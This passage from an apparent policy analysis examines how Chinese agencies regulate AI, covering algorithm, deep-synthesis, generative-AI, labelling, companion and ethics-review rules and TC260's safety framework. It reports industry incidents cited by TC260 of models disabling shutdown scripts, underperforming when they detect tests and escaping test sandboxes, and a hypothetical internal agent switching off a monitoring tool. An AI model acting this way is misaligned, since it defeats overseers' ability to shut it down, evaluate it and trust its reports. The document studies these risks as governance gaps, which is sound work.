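| Labelling, September 2025 | CAC, MIIT, police, broadcasting regulator | Services that generate content, and platforms that distribute it | The signatories | None; refers to other laws |
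| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20, January 2026 | National legislature | The state | None | None |
| Ethics review, March 2026 | MIIT, NDRC, education ministry, MOST, agriculture ministry, health commission, central bank, CAC, Chinese Academy of Sciences, China Association for Science and Technology | Organisations whose AI research or development carries ethical risks | MIIT, other ministries and provincial authorities | None; refers to other laws |
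| Humanlike companions, July 2026 | CAC, NDRC, MIIT, police, SAMR | Services that offer sustained emotional interaction | The signatories and the press authorities, with the CAC coordinating | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan for harm to life or health |

Only the first place on each list of signatories is a good guide to an agency's power. The other signatories follow the State Council's standard order of ministries, with other bodies at the end. Protocol therefore probably explains why the NDRC comes second on the generative AI rule and why the CAC comes eighth on the ethics measures, whose signatories are listed in GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments*.

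MIIT and the police co-signed every rule the CAC led. SAMR signed only the rules on recommendation algorithms and AI companions, which deal with how companies treat their customers. The commerce ministry and the Ministry of State Security signed none of them.

### Duties on services for the public

The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms mainly concern feeds, search rankings and delivery apps. They also cover chatbots, because the definition includes "generative or synthetic–type" algorithms, as translated in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022). A service that can sway public opinion or mobilise people must file its algorithm with the CAC within ten working days of launch. It must also conduct a security assessment. Users can switch off personalised recommendations, and companies may not use algorithms to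 get minors addicted or to charge customers unreasonably different prices.

The fines in these rules cover only some of the duties. A company that fails to file, or that designs an algorithm to addict its users, risks a fine of up to 100,000 yuan. A company that skips the security assessment faces only whatever penalties other laws and rules provide. The rules also forbid using algorithms to obstruct competitors, which explains why SAMR signed them. In this case, a second agency extended the rules to an area the CAC has little reason to care about.

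"Deep synthesis" is the regulators' term for AI-generated or AI-altered media. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) notes that officials preferred it to the politically charged "deepfakes". The deep synthesis rules, *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), require providers to review both prompts and results, keep logs, and verify users' real identities before letting them publish. Providers must also visibly label anything likely to mislead the public, such as cloned voices or chatbot text that imitates a person, and nobody may remove the labels.

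The deep-synthesis rules are unusual in two ways. First, they cover "technical supporters" as well as providers, so a lab that supplies a model for another company's app has its own duties, including managing its training data. Second, they require a security assessment of any tool that can generate or edit faces, voices, or depictions of objects or scenes that might affect national security. Whoever offers the tool must assess it or hire a professional body to do so. Chinese regulators can therefore tie a duty to a particular capability, but they have not yet done so for models that can hack or give advice on pathogens.

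The main rule for frontier labs is the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). It treats the provider of a chatbot as the producer of what the chatbot generates, so a lab cannot claim to be a neutral carrier of other people's words. A lab that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report to the authorities. If the lab finds a user breaking the law, it must restrict or cut off that user, keep the records and report the matter.

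These measures also cover how a lab builds its model. Providers must use training data and underlying models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and obtain consent for personal information unless the law allows an exception. They must give data labelers clear instructions and check samples of their work. During an inspection, the lab has to explain the source, scale and type of its training data and how its algorithms work. These substantial demands concern the legality and quality of data, so a lab could meet all of them and still build a very dangerous model.

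The 2023 measures have the longest list of signatories of any CAC-led text and, unlike the CAC's other three departmental rules, don't name a coordinator. They require each agency to manage generative AI "based on their respective duties" but don't specify which agency acts first. The CAC leads in practice partly because the measures use the CAC-run filing procedure from the 2022 rules. The measures also allow the CAC to ask other institutions to block foreign services that break Chinese rules.

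The labelling measures of 2025 added technical requirements to what had been a general duty to label AI-generated content. Legal 500 describes two kinds of label, one that users can see and another hidden in the file's metadata. Distribution platforms must check for the hidden label and warn viewers. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, specifies how to apply both labels. Providers may supply content without the visible label if a user asks for it and the user agreement makes that user responsible for labelling it, but they must then keep a record for at least six months.

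### The companion rule

The 2026 rule on humanlike companions is much more detailed than the earlier ones. It covers services for the Chinese public that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research are exempt unless they involve that kind of interaction. A general chatbot that is outside the rule when it debugs code may therefore come under it when it plays a user's romantic partner.

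*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) is the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full rule. The rule bars providers from flattering users so much that they become dependent or damage their real relationships, and from manipulating users into unreasonable decisions. If a user shows clear signs of suicide or self-harm, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The ban on virtual partners for minors also covers virtual relatives, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other companion service.

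The rule also regulates training. Providers must make model output safer through methods such as adversarial training, in which developers train a model on hostile inputs. Providers must also evaluate the safety of any synthetic training data. They may not train on sensitive personal information from users' conversations without separate consent, unless a law or administrative regulation provides otherwise. The rule, which addresses emotional dependence, requires more technical safety work than any other text on the list.

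Providers send their security assessments to the provincial cyberspace office, which shares them with other departments. The same office reviews the assessments on paper each year and can inspect providers on site. Other agencies can also supervise and inspect, but they normally learn about a service from a file that the CAC's system collected. So if a provider's self-assessment omits a problem, each agency that receives a copy is likely to miss it.

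Not every agency that signed the rule is named in all of its penalty provisions. The NDRC is listed among the agencies that punish violations under existing laws and administrative regulations. Where those contain no penalty, the rule names the CAC, MIIT, the police "and other" departments, but not the NDRC, to issue its own warnings. The higher fine, of up to 200,000 yuan, applies when a violation endangers people's lives or health and causes actual harm. This is the most the State Council allows a departmental rule to impose.

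A company that launches a companion chatbot has to follow all five CAC-led texts. It needs an algorithm filing under the 2022 rules, a system for reviewing prompts under the deep-synthesis rules, lawful training data under the 2023 measures, labels under the 2025 measures and a security assessment under the companion rule. Zou and Zhang had warned that issuing "interim" rules to test an approach could produce a patchwork of overlapping instruments. Much of this overlap exists because one agency has repeatedly issued rules, so merging the ministries would not remove it.

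### Where the heavier penalties come from

A document's legal form affects whether it can create penalties. The four rules on algorithms, deep synthesis, generative AI and AI companions are numbered orders, the form in which Chinese agencies must publish departmental rules. The labelling and ethics measures are notices, which rank lower. Companies still have to take them seriously, but the Administrative Penalty Law doesn't allow notices to create penalties. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls the ethics measures a "trial guideline", which understates how much of their text is requirements.

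All of the departmental rules and both sets of measures therefore refer to stronger laws. The Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of a company's annual turnover. Since its latest revision, the Cybersecurity Law allows fines of up to 10 million yuan for the worst failures to stop prohibited content. Where no such law applies, regulators acting under the 2023 measures can only issue warnings, criticize the company publicly, order it to correct the problem or suspend the service. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) notes that the final text dropped the fines in the draft.

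As a result, the punishment a lab could face depends largely on what the older laws cover. A lab that leaks users' conversations could be fined heavily. One that fails to prevent discrimination when designing an algorithm, as the 2023 measures also require, would more likely be ordered to fix the problem. Suspension is the important exception, because a company whose main product is a chatbot would suffer far more from losing it for a month than from most of these fines.

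The AI article in the revised Cybersecurity Law requires the state to support AI innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and security supervision, but it puts no duty on companies. Its main use may be to give ministries a law to cite when they write AI rules. Under the Legislation Law, a departmental rule may not add to companies' obligations without a basis in a law or a State Council measure. The AI rules so far rest mainly on laws about networks, data and personal information, which would fit poorly with a duty to test for dangerous capabilities. Legal 500 sees the new article as a legislative basis for later AI rules.

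### The exemption for research and internal use

The largest gap in the rules is the 2023 measures' deliberate exemption for companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use generative AI but "do not provide generative AI services to the domestic public". The measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China.

This exclusion can be read in two ways. If it depends on the organisation, DeepSeek loses the exemption as soon as it runs a public chatbot, and the measures could apply to its unreleased models as well. If it depends on the activity, each model stays exempt until the lab offers it to the public. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, take the second view in *平衡与发展*, writing that the final text excludes research, development and use that do not serve the domestic public. In their view, this greatly reduces the burden on companies developing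 models and reassures those that want to use generative AI in their own work.

Reading the measures by activity makes more sense, since the other reading would regulate an identical experiment differently depending on whether the lab also had an app. Under this reading, the measures apply to training mostly after the fact. Once a model becomes a public service, officials can ask where the training data came from. Before that, the lab does not have to announce a large training run, periodically test the model for dangerous abilities, or stop training if it finds one.

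Suppose a lab finishes a model that is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities and decides not to release it, but lets thousands of copies write code, run experiments and manage the company's servers. The 2023 measures would not require the lab to register the model or have it tested by outsiders. If one copy exceeded its permissions and switched off a monitoring tool, no AI-specific rule would clearly require the lab to tell anyone. Under general law, the lab must still protect its network and personal data and report serious cybersecurity incidents, but regulators might never learn of a near miss that caused no outage or leak.

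Some external uses are also exempt or unclear. A model that a lab offers only to foreigners falls outside the 2023 measures. Zou and Zhang also read the measures as excluding industrial applications that don't serve the public directly. But the measures count access through a programming interface as a service, so it is unclear whether they cover a lab that sells such access to a factory for internal use. When a lab publishes weights, whoever builds a public chatbot on them becomes the provider, and the lab may not be providing a service.

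### Ethics review inside the lab

The ethics measures are the main exception to this pattern, because they cover research and development directly. They apply when an AI project may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. This scope is broad enough to include most frontier models, whether or not the lab plans to release them.

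Before such a project starts, its leader has to apply to the organisation's own ethics committee or to an outside service centre. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* gives a full translation of the procedure. The application describes the project's algorithms, data, testing methods and intended users, and includes a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five committee members meet to consider it, and the committee normally decides within 30 days. They assess fairness, privacy, transparency, accountability and human well-being, as well as whether the system is robust in extreme situations and whether users can control it and intervene. In most cases, the committee checks approved projects at least once a year, and it can suspend or end them.

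Three kinds of project need a second review by outside experts:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

The last category comes closest to covering loss of control. It would probably include software that drives a car or runs a chemical plant. A coding agent that works inside an AI lab fits less easily, because people don't usually think of writing code as a safety risk. The lab makes the first judgement about whether a system fits, because the lab applies for expert review.

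An exemption in the measures means that, on paper, some internal models face a stricter ethics procedure than released ones. Projects that already need registration as generative AI, deep-synthesis or recommendation services may skip the expert review if their regulators consider ethics during registration. The CAC's procedure then replaces the one MIIT designed. A model that a lab keeps for itself doesn't go through registration, so it can't use the exemption and needs expert review if it belongs to one of the three categories that require it.

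The safeguard looks weak in practice. The lab appoints the committee that reviews its work, although the measures call for it to be independent. The outside experts check whether the committee's opinion is compliant and reasonable, but they are not required to test the model. Central state-owned companies apply to a ministry for this expert review, while others, including private labs, apply to provincial authorities. Geopolitechs writes that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, but the measures contain no such requirement.

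Authority over the process is also split. MOST guides supervision of scientific ethics in general, MIIT governs AI ethics with other departments, and each ministry or province supervises organisations in its own area. The police did not sign. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported in May that MIIT would first try out the system in regions with national pilot zones for AI innovation. It is safer to treat the review requirement as a duty to keep records than as a control on dangerous research until there is evidence that a committee has stopped or changed a frontier project.

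### The legal status of the opinions on AI agents

The *Implementation Opinions* on AI agents, which the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued in May 2026, do not directly bind companies. The ethics measures took effect when MIIT issued them on 20 March, according to the Chinese text in a newsletter of the Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences. The rules on AI companions took effect on 15 July, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Zhao writes in *China's new AI rules* that China introduced all three in July 2026, but only the companion rules started that month.

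The agent opinions have no start date, no penalty clause and no article defining who must comply. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates all 38 items, most of which direct officials to research, explore, support or encourage something. One item calls for faster work on policies and regulations for agents, which implies that the opinions are not themselves the regulation. A CAC official, asked what would happen next, promised supporting policies and better coordination among the three agencies but did not mention inspecting companies.

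Even so, the opinions give a good idea of what binding rules might contain. They distinguish decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions an agent may make alone. Users would always keep the final say. In sensitive sectors, the CAC and the responsible regulators would decide where companies may use agents. They could also require companies to register, test and recall agents, within the limits of the law and security standards. For office work and entertainment, companies would mostly assess themselves.

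The CAC official named loss of control over an agent's behaviour as one of the risks that prompted the document, along with privacy leaks and unauthorised operations. Chinese regulators have therefore officially recognised the problem and chosen guidance for now. Binding rules still apply to an agent that generates content for the public, because it is a generative AI service under the 2023 measures and has the usual duties on content and data. Those measures don't cover which files it may delete or how much money it may spend.

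### Duties that courts create

Chinese courts add obligations that don't depend on any ministry. In a case about the children's character Ultraman, the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court held that an AI platform can share liability for copyright infringement if it profits from the infringing activity and fails to take reasonable steps to review and manage it. A court in Changsha held that a platform storing infringing AI video clips on its own servers could not escape responsibility by calling itself a technical service provider.

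Other cases protect people from being imitated by AI. Legal 500 reports that the Beijing Internet Court found a violation when an AI companion app used a person's name and likeness without permission. The same court treated the facial data in a face-swapping app as protected personal information. The Supreme People's Court has published representative cases in which unauthorised voice cloning infringed a person's rights. Lower courts have good reason to follow these cases, though they are not bound by them as American courts are by precedent.

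False answers are harder to sue over. In what Legal 500 calls China's first case about AI hallucination, the Hangzhou Internet Court classified generative AI as a service rather than a product. Manufacturers can be liable for a defective product even if they were careful, whereas someone harmed by a service usually has to prove fault. A lab that can show it took sensible precautions is therefore in a fairly strong position, which at least gives it a reason to take them and write them down.

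Lawsuits make up for some weaknesses of overlapping regulators. The victim detects the violation and has a personal reason to pursue it, so free-riding among agencies matters less. The cap on fines in departmental rules also doesn't limit compensation. But a lawsuit requires an identifiable victim who knows what happened, such as a person whose voice was stolen. A lawsuit would come far too late to prevent harm from an engineered pathogen, and an agent that exceeds its permissions unnoticed inside a lab may leave nobody able to sue.

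### Risks compared with duties

The next table sorts the binding duties by risk instead of by document. "Agencies" means those responsible under the texts or under their own general mandates.

| Risk | Main binding duties | Agencies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited content | Prevent it; stop it when found, correct the model and report | CAC, police, MIIT, broadcasting and press authorities | Overlap |
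| Deception by synthetic media | Add visible and hidden labels; verify users; assess tools that edit faces and voices | CAC, MIIT, police, broadcasting regulator | Overlap |
| Harm to minors | Prevent addiction; offer a minors' mode; provide no virtual partners or relatives | CAC, MIIT, police, SAMR | Overlap, with the strictest duties on companions |
| Misuse of personal data | Obtain consent where required; limit what the service collects and keeps | CAC, MIIT, police | Overlap |
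| Cyber misuse | Cut off and report users found breaking the law; supply no tools made specifically for intrusion | Police, CAC, MIIT | Partial gap: no duty to test a general model's hacking ability |
| Help with weapons | Block illegal content; cut off and report users found breaking the law | CAC, police | Gap: no specific duty to test for this ability or limit it |
| Loss of control | Ethics review of whether users can control the system; expert review of some autonomous systems | MIIT, MOST, provincial authorities | Large gap: no required test and no AI-specific incident reporting |

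The agencies' authority overlaps most when the harm is visible in a service's output. If a public chatbot produced an unlabelled fake video of an official taking a bribe, the CAC, the police, MIIT and the broadcasting regulator could all claim authority. The police would look for a crime, the broadcasting regulator would look for illicit video, and the CAC could act against the lab for both the content and the missing label. The rules require the lab to cooperate with each of them.

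For severe risks, the duties usually begin after someone notices misuse. A lab must cut off a user it catches planning a cyberattack, but it doesn't have to watch for such users in any specified way. The ban on supplying tools made specifically for intrusion also fits general-purpose models badly, because a model that can break into a bank's network can also help the bank's engineers secure it.

The rules lack specific duties more than legal power. The 2023 measures forbid content that endangers national security, and a determined regulator could read this to include instructions for a nerve agent. The police can investigate anyone who helps make a weapon. But the texts don't require a lab to measure the risk in advance, or an official to read the result.

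On this evidence, the prediction about clustered duties is mostly right. The CAC's rules are strictest about content and, more recently, psychological harm, and SAMR's influence shows in the articles on competition and pricing. The ethics measures fit less well, because they are the only text that addresses whether people can control a system during research, yet the agency leading them, MIIT, exists to promote industry. But they also have the weakest penalties and rely on the lab to review itself, as one would expect from an agency that doesn't want to slow the industry down.

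A single regulator with the CAC's priorities might have left the same gap, so divided authority isn't the only possible explanation. The leadership cared about political content long before it worried about rogue AI. Scholars led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have proposed a general AI law with a dedicated regulator, separate duties for foundation models and licences for high-risk activities. The legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026. A law like the one proposed could impose duties on labs when they develop a powerful model, not only once they open it to the public.

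## Standards and guidance on severe risks

Until the legislature passes such a law, Chinese bodies address severe risks mostly in non-binding documents. The most important is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which pairs a long list of risks with countermeasures. TC260, the standards committee that the CAC oversees, has published a new version every September since 2024 and bases later standards on the framework.

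Well before 2024, Chinese leaders were calling for AI that was "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", but the Carnegie Endowment (2024) argues that they seemed to mean national security and sovereign control over the technology. Carnegie found the first hint of concern about frontier systems themselves in ethical norms that an expert committee of the science ministry (MOST) issued in September 2021. TC260 now writes most of the official documents on the subject.

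### Three versions of the framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) already raised the two best-known severe risks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, its concerns included malicious actors obtaining knowledge about nuclear or biochemical weapons and, in an extreme case, AI developing self-awareness and escaping human control. Geopolitechs likens this version to a "declaration" because it set out goals and principles but left most of the method for later. AI Safety in China nonetheless judged the framework's treatment of frontier risks substantial.

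TC260 went further on weapons in version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025. Sheehan and Singer read it as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that models inevitably pick up dual-use knowledge in training. TC260 proposed that developers keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons out of their training data. It also pointed out that extremists might get this knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. Filtering the training data would not prevent that, so a lab would also have to test the finished model with search enabled.

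Version 2.0 also contained the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. TC260 worried that flaws in a base model would spread to every product built on it, and that criminals would find it easier to train "malicious models". The only technical remedy it proposed was stronger assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. They are right, because such assessment would not stop a criminal from downloading a sound model and retraining it for malicious use.

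To address loss of control, TC260 added a principle about trustworthy use and an appendix under which humans make the final decision at critical stages. It also suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. China Daily quotes Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory calling the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance. A circuit breaker is a sensible precaution, but it works only if someone notices the problem in time and the model doesn't interfere with the switch.

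Version 2.0 also introduced a way to grade risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European standards project in China, describes five levels, from low to extremely serious. The grade depends on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. TC260 asked each sector's regulators to adapt the scheme. That suits banks and hospitals, which have their own regulators, but a general-purpose model has no sector. A model used only by a lab's own engineers would also score low on scale of use, however capable it was.

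TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which the CAC hosts on its website, is mostly about AI that takes actions. TC260 released it on 14 September 2026 at the opening of the national cybersecurity week. The official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre among the bodies that helped write it. In the preface, TC260 names automated cyberattacks and AI that recursively improves itself as new dangers, and asks whether the technology might develop in ways people cannot foresee or control. The preface does not name weapons of mass destruction among the new dangers.

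The most striking passage concerns models that misbehave without any attacker. TC260 lists models that take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive the people testing them, or hide what they can do. It cites industry reports of three kinds of incident:

- a model kept working after a user told it to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script;
- a model noticed that it was in a test and deliberately performed worse or concealed what it had done;
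- a model broke out of its isolated test environment and into real outside systems to get a better score.

TC260 concludes that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations. This is a problem for Chinese regulation, which relies heavily on tests before release. If a model can recognise one agency's test, a second agency that runs a similar test will probably be fooled too.

TC260 covers agents at much greater length than before, including a nine-page appendix in the Chinese text that is longer than the other two appendices combined. It sorts agents' risks into identity and permissions, planning, tool use, and memory. In the part on cyberattacks, it warns that an agent pursuing a legitimate task might attack a computer system without being told to. A filter for malicious users would miss this because the user has asked for nothing wrong.

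Version 3.0 favors neither open nor closed models. According to TC260, the developer of a closed model sets the safeguards alone and outsiders can hardly audit them, while users can remove the safeguards from an open model and nobody can update every copy. In a state television interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the presenter said that the new version draws red lines for downloading and using open-source models. A voluntary framework is unlikely to deter someone who downloads a model to commit a crime, so the lab's decision to publish the weights matters more.

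Version 3.0 of the framework includes guidelines for model research and development, so on paper it covers the stage that the 2023 generative AI measures leave out. But TC260 calls innovation the "first priority", and its plans for the worst outcomes remain vague. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) quotes an earlier call in the framework for "consensus-based guidelines" on catastrophic risks. In version 3.0, TC260 still proposes to study them.

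### From a list of risks to an obligation

A risk in the framework can become something a lab has to act on, usually in this order:

1. TC260 names the risk and suggests countermeasures.
2. It puts a standard on the subject into a roadmap. The first, a draft "AI Safety Standards System", appeared in January 2025, four months after version 1.0.
3. A working group drafts the standard with companies and research institutes. For AI this is now often WG9, TC260's new working group on AI safety and security.
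4. The national standards authorities publish it as a recommended standard.
5. The CAC uses it as a test when a lab registers a service.
6. A binding rule cites the standard, or the authorities make it mandatory.

For most labs, the fifth step matters more than the sixth, because a lab that fails a registration test may have no product to sell.

The early steps can be fast. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a national standard on grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States will with a comparable voluntary framework from its standards institute, NIST. They cite the labelling of AI-generated content, which went from the roadmap to a mandatory standard within months.

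Labelling was easier to standardize than severe risks would be, because the CAC and its co-signatories had already required labels in the 2022 deep synthesis rules. Engineers only had to settle how to apply them. No such duty exists for weapons knowledge or loss of control, so someone would have to decide how much help with a pathogen is too much and which agency may stop a model that gives it.

The first national standards on AI security covered current harms, but that is weak evidence that officials rejected frontier risks. According to AI Safety in China, national plans for AI standards explicitly mentioned those risks in early 2025. The standards released later that year were based on drafts from 2024, so the plans had little chance to change them. AI Safety in China also reported that a later guideline on responding to AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly. This is harder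 to justify, because an emergency guideline is an obvious place to address them.

Regulators may act before a standard is finished. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that version 3.0 is not compulsory but that regulators can measure companies against it (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). Wen gave no example of a regulator doing so. Still, a cautious compliance officer would probably prepare for that possibility, particularly at a lab that needs the CAC's goodwill for its next registration.

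Courts could also give TC260's voluntary list of precautions some legal weight, but only after someone had suffered harm and sued. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes an opinion of the Supreme People's Court under which a provider of generative AI software is liable only if it was at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers have a greater duty of care when their systems are more autonomous. A judge deciding what a careful developer of agents would have done may well look at TC260's list.

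The severe risks have moved along this path at different speeds.

| Risk | Treatment in the framework | Progress beyond the framework | What a lab still doesn't face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons knowledge | Raised in 1.0; training-data countermeasure in 2.0 | General references to frontier risks in standards plans | A required test of how much the model helps |
| AI-enabled cyberattacks | Its own section in 3.0 | Some testing by bodies under MIIT and by the Ministry of State Security | A published pass mark for release |
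| Misuse of open weights | Raised in 2.0; more detail in 3.0 | Little | A required check before it publishes weights |
| Errors and misuse of agents | Long appendix in 3.0 | A detailed TC260 threat report; proposed MIIT standards; the May 2026 opinions | A specific test for agents at registration |
| Loss of control | Present in 1.0; a principle since 2.0 | Some measures in the work on agents; ethics review inside labs | A required test or an outside inspection |

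Guidance on AI agents is the most developed. TC260 published a 90-page report on them before version 3.0, which AI Safety in China summarises. The report lists 11 threats and matching countermeasures, mostly for near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. It also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. If there is a usable standard on loss of control soon, it will probably come from this work on agents, as a technical requirement for office software, long before any rule on superintelligence.

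In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, said that China urgently needs regular professional tests for poisoned training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Guardrails stop a model from answering a question about nerve agents, so the lack of regular testing is a large gap. Wang also said that coordination needs to improve where AI overlaps with data security and personal information, fields that several agencies share.

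In the same report, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that would combine companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Spot checks would help a great deal, because a lab couldn't tune its model to a test it didn't expect. Third-party verification would be more valuable if the verifier ran its own tests instead of just reading the lab's report.

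### Parallel work under the industry ministry

MIIT has its own standards and testing bodies. In July 2026 one of them, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark for generative AI. The centre argued that current frameworks don't meet complex governance needs and that industry needs a standard testing platform (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). This is a fairly direct claim to work that TC260 already does.

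The benchmark will score models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will combine human oversight with stress tests and automated fuzzing, which feeds a system many varied inputs to find failures. Testers will look for invented facts, data leaks and jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety training.

MIIT's centre plans to cover 31 risks in five categories. The national standard behind the CAC's registration tests also lists 31 risks in five categories, mostly about prohibited content, discrimination and violations of people's rights. The match suggests that the centre took its list from the standard. If so, its tests would mainly duplicate the CAC's and add little on severe risks.

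Even with the same list, MIIT's version could reveal different failures, because a model may refuse a plainly worded question but answer it after a jailbreak. Serious jailbreak testing would also supply some of the guardrail tests that Wang wants. The simplest way to make the benchmark useful for severe risks would be to add questions on weapons and hacking to the jailbreak tests, since the centre will already have built the tools to run them.

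CAICT, the research academy under MIIT, ranks severe risks lower than TC260's language would suggest. In a report that AI Safety in China describes, CAICT proposed setting priorities by the severity of a harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence "medium-low", below data leaks by chatbots in certain industries, which it rated "medium". CAICT did recommend long-term monitoring.

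The ranking counts low technological maturity as a reason to wait, which makes sense for a harm that officials can correct after it appears but much less sense for one they may be unable to reverse. CAICT's ranking also predates TC260's account of models disabling shutdown scripts and breaking into outside systems. Those incidents are far from a permanent loss of human control, but they make a low estimate of its near-term likelihood harder to defend.

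CAICT has done more practical work on hacking, where it tests coding models for cyber misuse. The Ministry of State Security (MSS) also helps test for cyber vulnerabilities, but Sheehan gives no details. The ministry could be looking for vulnerabilities in a lab's own software or measuring how well a model finds them in other people's. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) adds that the minister, Chen Yixin, has called for stronger AI security, but that doesn't show which kind of testing the ministry does.

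An intelligence service has its own uses for a model that finds vulnerabilities, so the Ministry of State Security (MSS) may be more interested in knowing about that ability than in making a lab remove it. This is a guess based on the ministry's mandate, but it is a reason not to count MSS testing as a safety check until there is evidence that the testing has changed or delayed a release.

These documents don't give labs plainly contradictory instructions. They come closest to conflict over priorities, since TC260 has made preventing loss of control one of its five governance principles, while CAICT would rank it fairly low. A lab can satisfy both by completing the paperwork for TC260 and spending its money on preventing data leaks.

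### Wider coverage or an easier choice

Rival standards bodies could improve safety if each addressed risks that the others had neglected. Work on agents supports this. In March 2026 MIIT asked for comments on 121 proposed industry standards, including security requirements for the model context protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data. 每日经济新闻's *全国网络安全标准化技术委员会发布《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》* (2026) links to the announcement. TC260's framework describes the danger of hijacked tools in general terms, while a standard for one protocol could specify what engineers need to fix.

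In September 2025, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry, joined China Telecom, Huawei, Ant Group and several universities in publishing a white paper on agent security (Shanghai Jiao Tong University, *First White Paper on AI Agent Security Governance*, 2025). Bodies linked to the CAC, MIIT and the police thus all turned their attention to AI agents within about a year.

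The standards bodies concentrated on agent security and gave weapons knowledge much less attention. Commercial demand probably explains this better than the relative danger does. Companies want to sell agents to banks and factories, which want to see a security standard before they buy. A company doesn't need a certificate on pathogen risks to sell a customer-service bot. Competition between standards bodies therefore seems to widen coverage where buyers want a standard, which mostly excludes severe risks.

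A lab facing several standards could pick the easiest only if one agency accepted another's test in place of its own. In the known case of substitution, CAC registration can replace the expert review in MIIT's ethics measures, but no published rule lets a lab use a good score on MIIT's benchmark to skip the CAC's registration tests. Labs could still choose which results to advertise, and a high score on an official benchmark would look reassuring to customers who didn't know what it left out.

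AI labs in China face few competing rules on severe risks. No agency is known to have introduced a mandatory test for whether a model helps with weapons or for loss of control, as the theory of divided mandates predicted.

China had a chance to create a body with that job in 2024, when some Chinese experts pressed the government to set up an AI safety institute. Sheehan heard that parts of the bureaucracy competed for control of it. The rivalry ended with the government settling on an association of existing organisations, including CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reportedly under the planning commission. The association gave them a shared name but did not change who did the testing, and Sheehan finds it unclear whether it has any power beyond that of its members.

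The agencies' experts are also less separate than they look on an organisation chart. CAICT's 2025 report on AI safety governance had four authors, who came from CAICT, an industry alliance, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, according to ChinAI, a newsletter of translations. Such contact spreads knowledge quickly, but it also makes different agencies more likely to overlook the same things.

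Labs take part in both efforts. Version 2.0 lists Alibaba in its acknowledgements, and MIIT's centre invited companies to help build its benchmark. Excluding labs would make the tests worse, because their engineers know more about the models than most officials do. But a lab that wants an easy standard can ask for it while the standard is still a draft, so it has little need to look for a more lenient agency.

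## How the agencies bargained over the rules

A ministry or a lab that dislikes a proposed duty can remove it most easily while officials are still drafting, and outsiders see little of that stage. For the 2023 rule on generative AI, they have the CAC's April draft, the July text that seven agencies signed, a few dates, and participants' public statements. They don't have the versions in between or a record of what the ministries told one another. They also have to guess at part of what companies said in their comments on the draft. *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (Sun and Zeng, 2023) infers the likely content of those comments from public statements by companies and lawyers.

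### How researchers reconstruct the drafting

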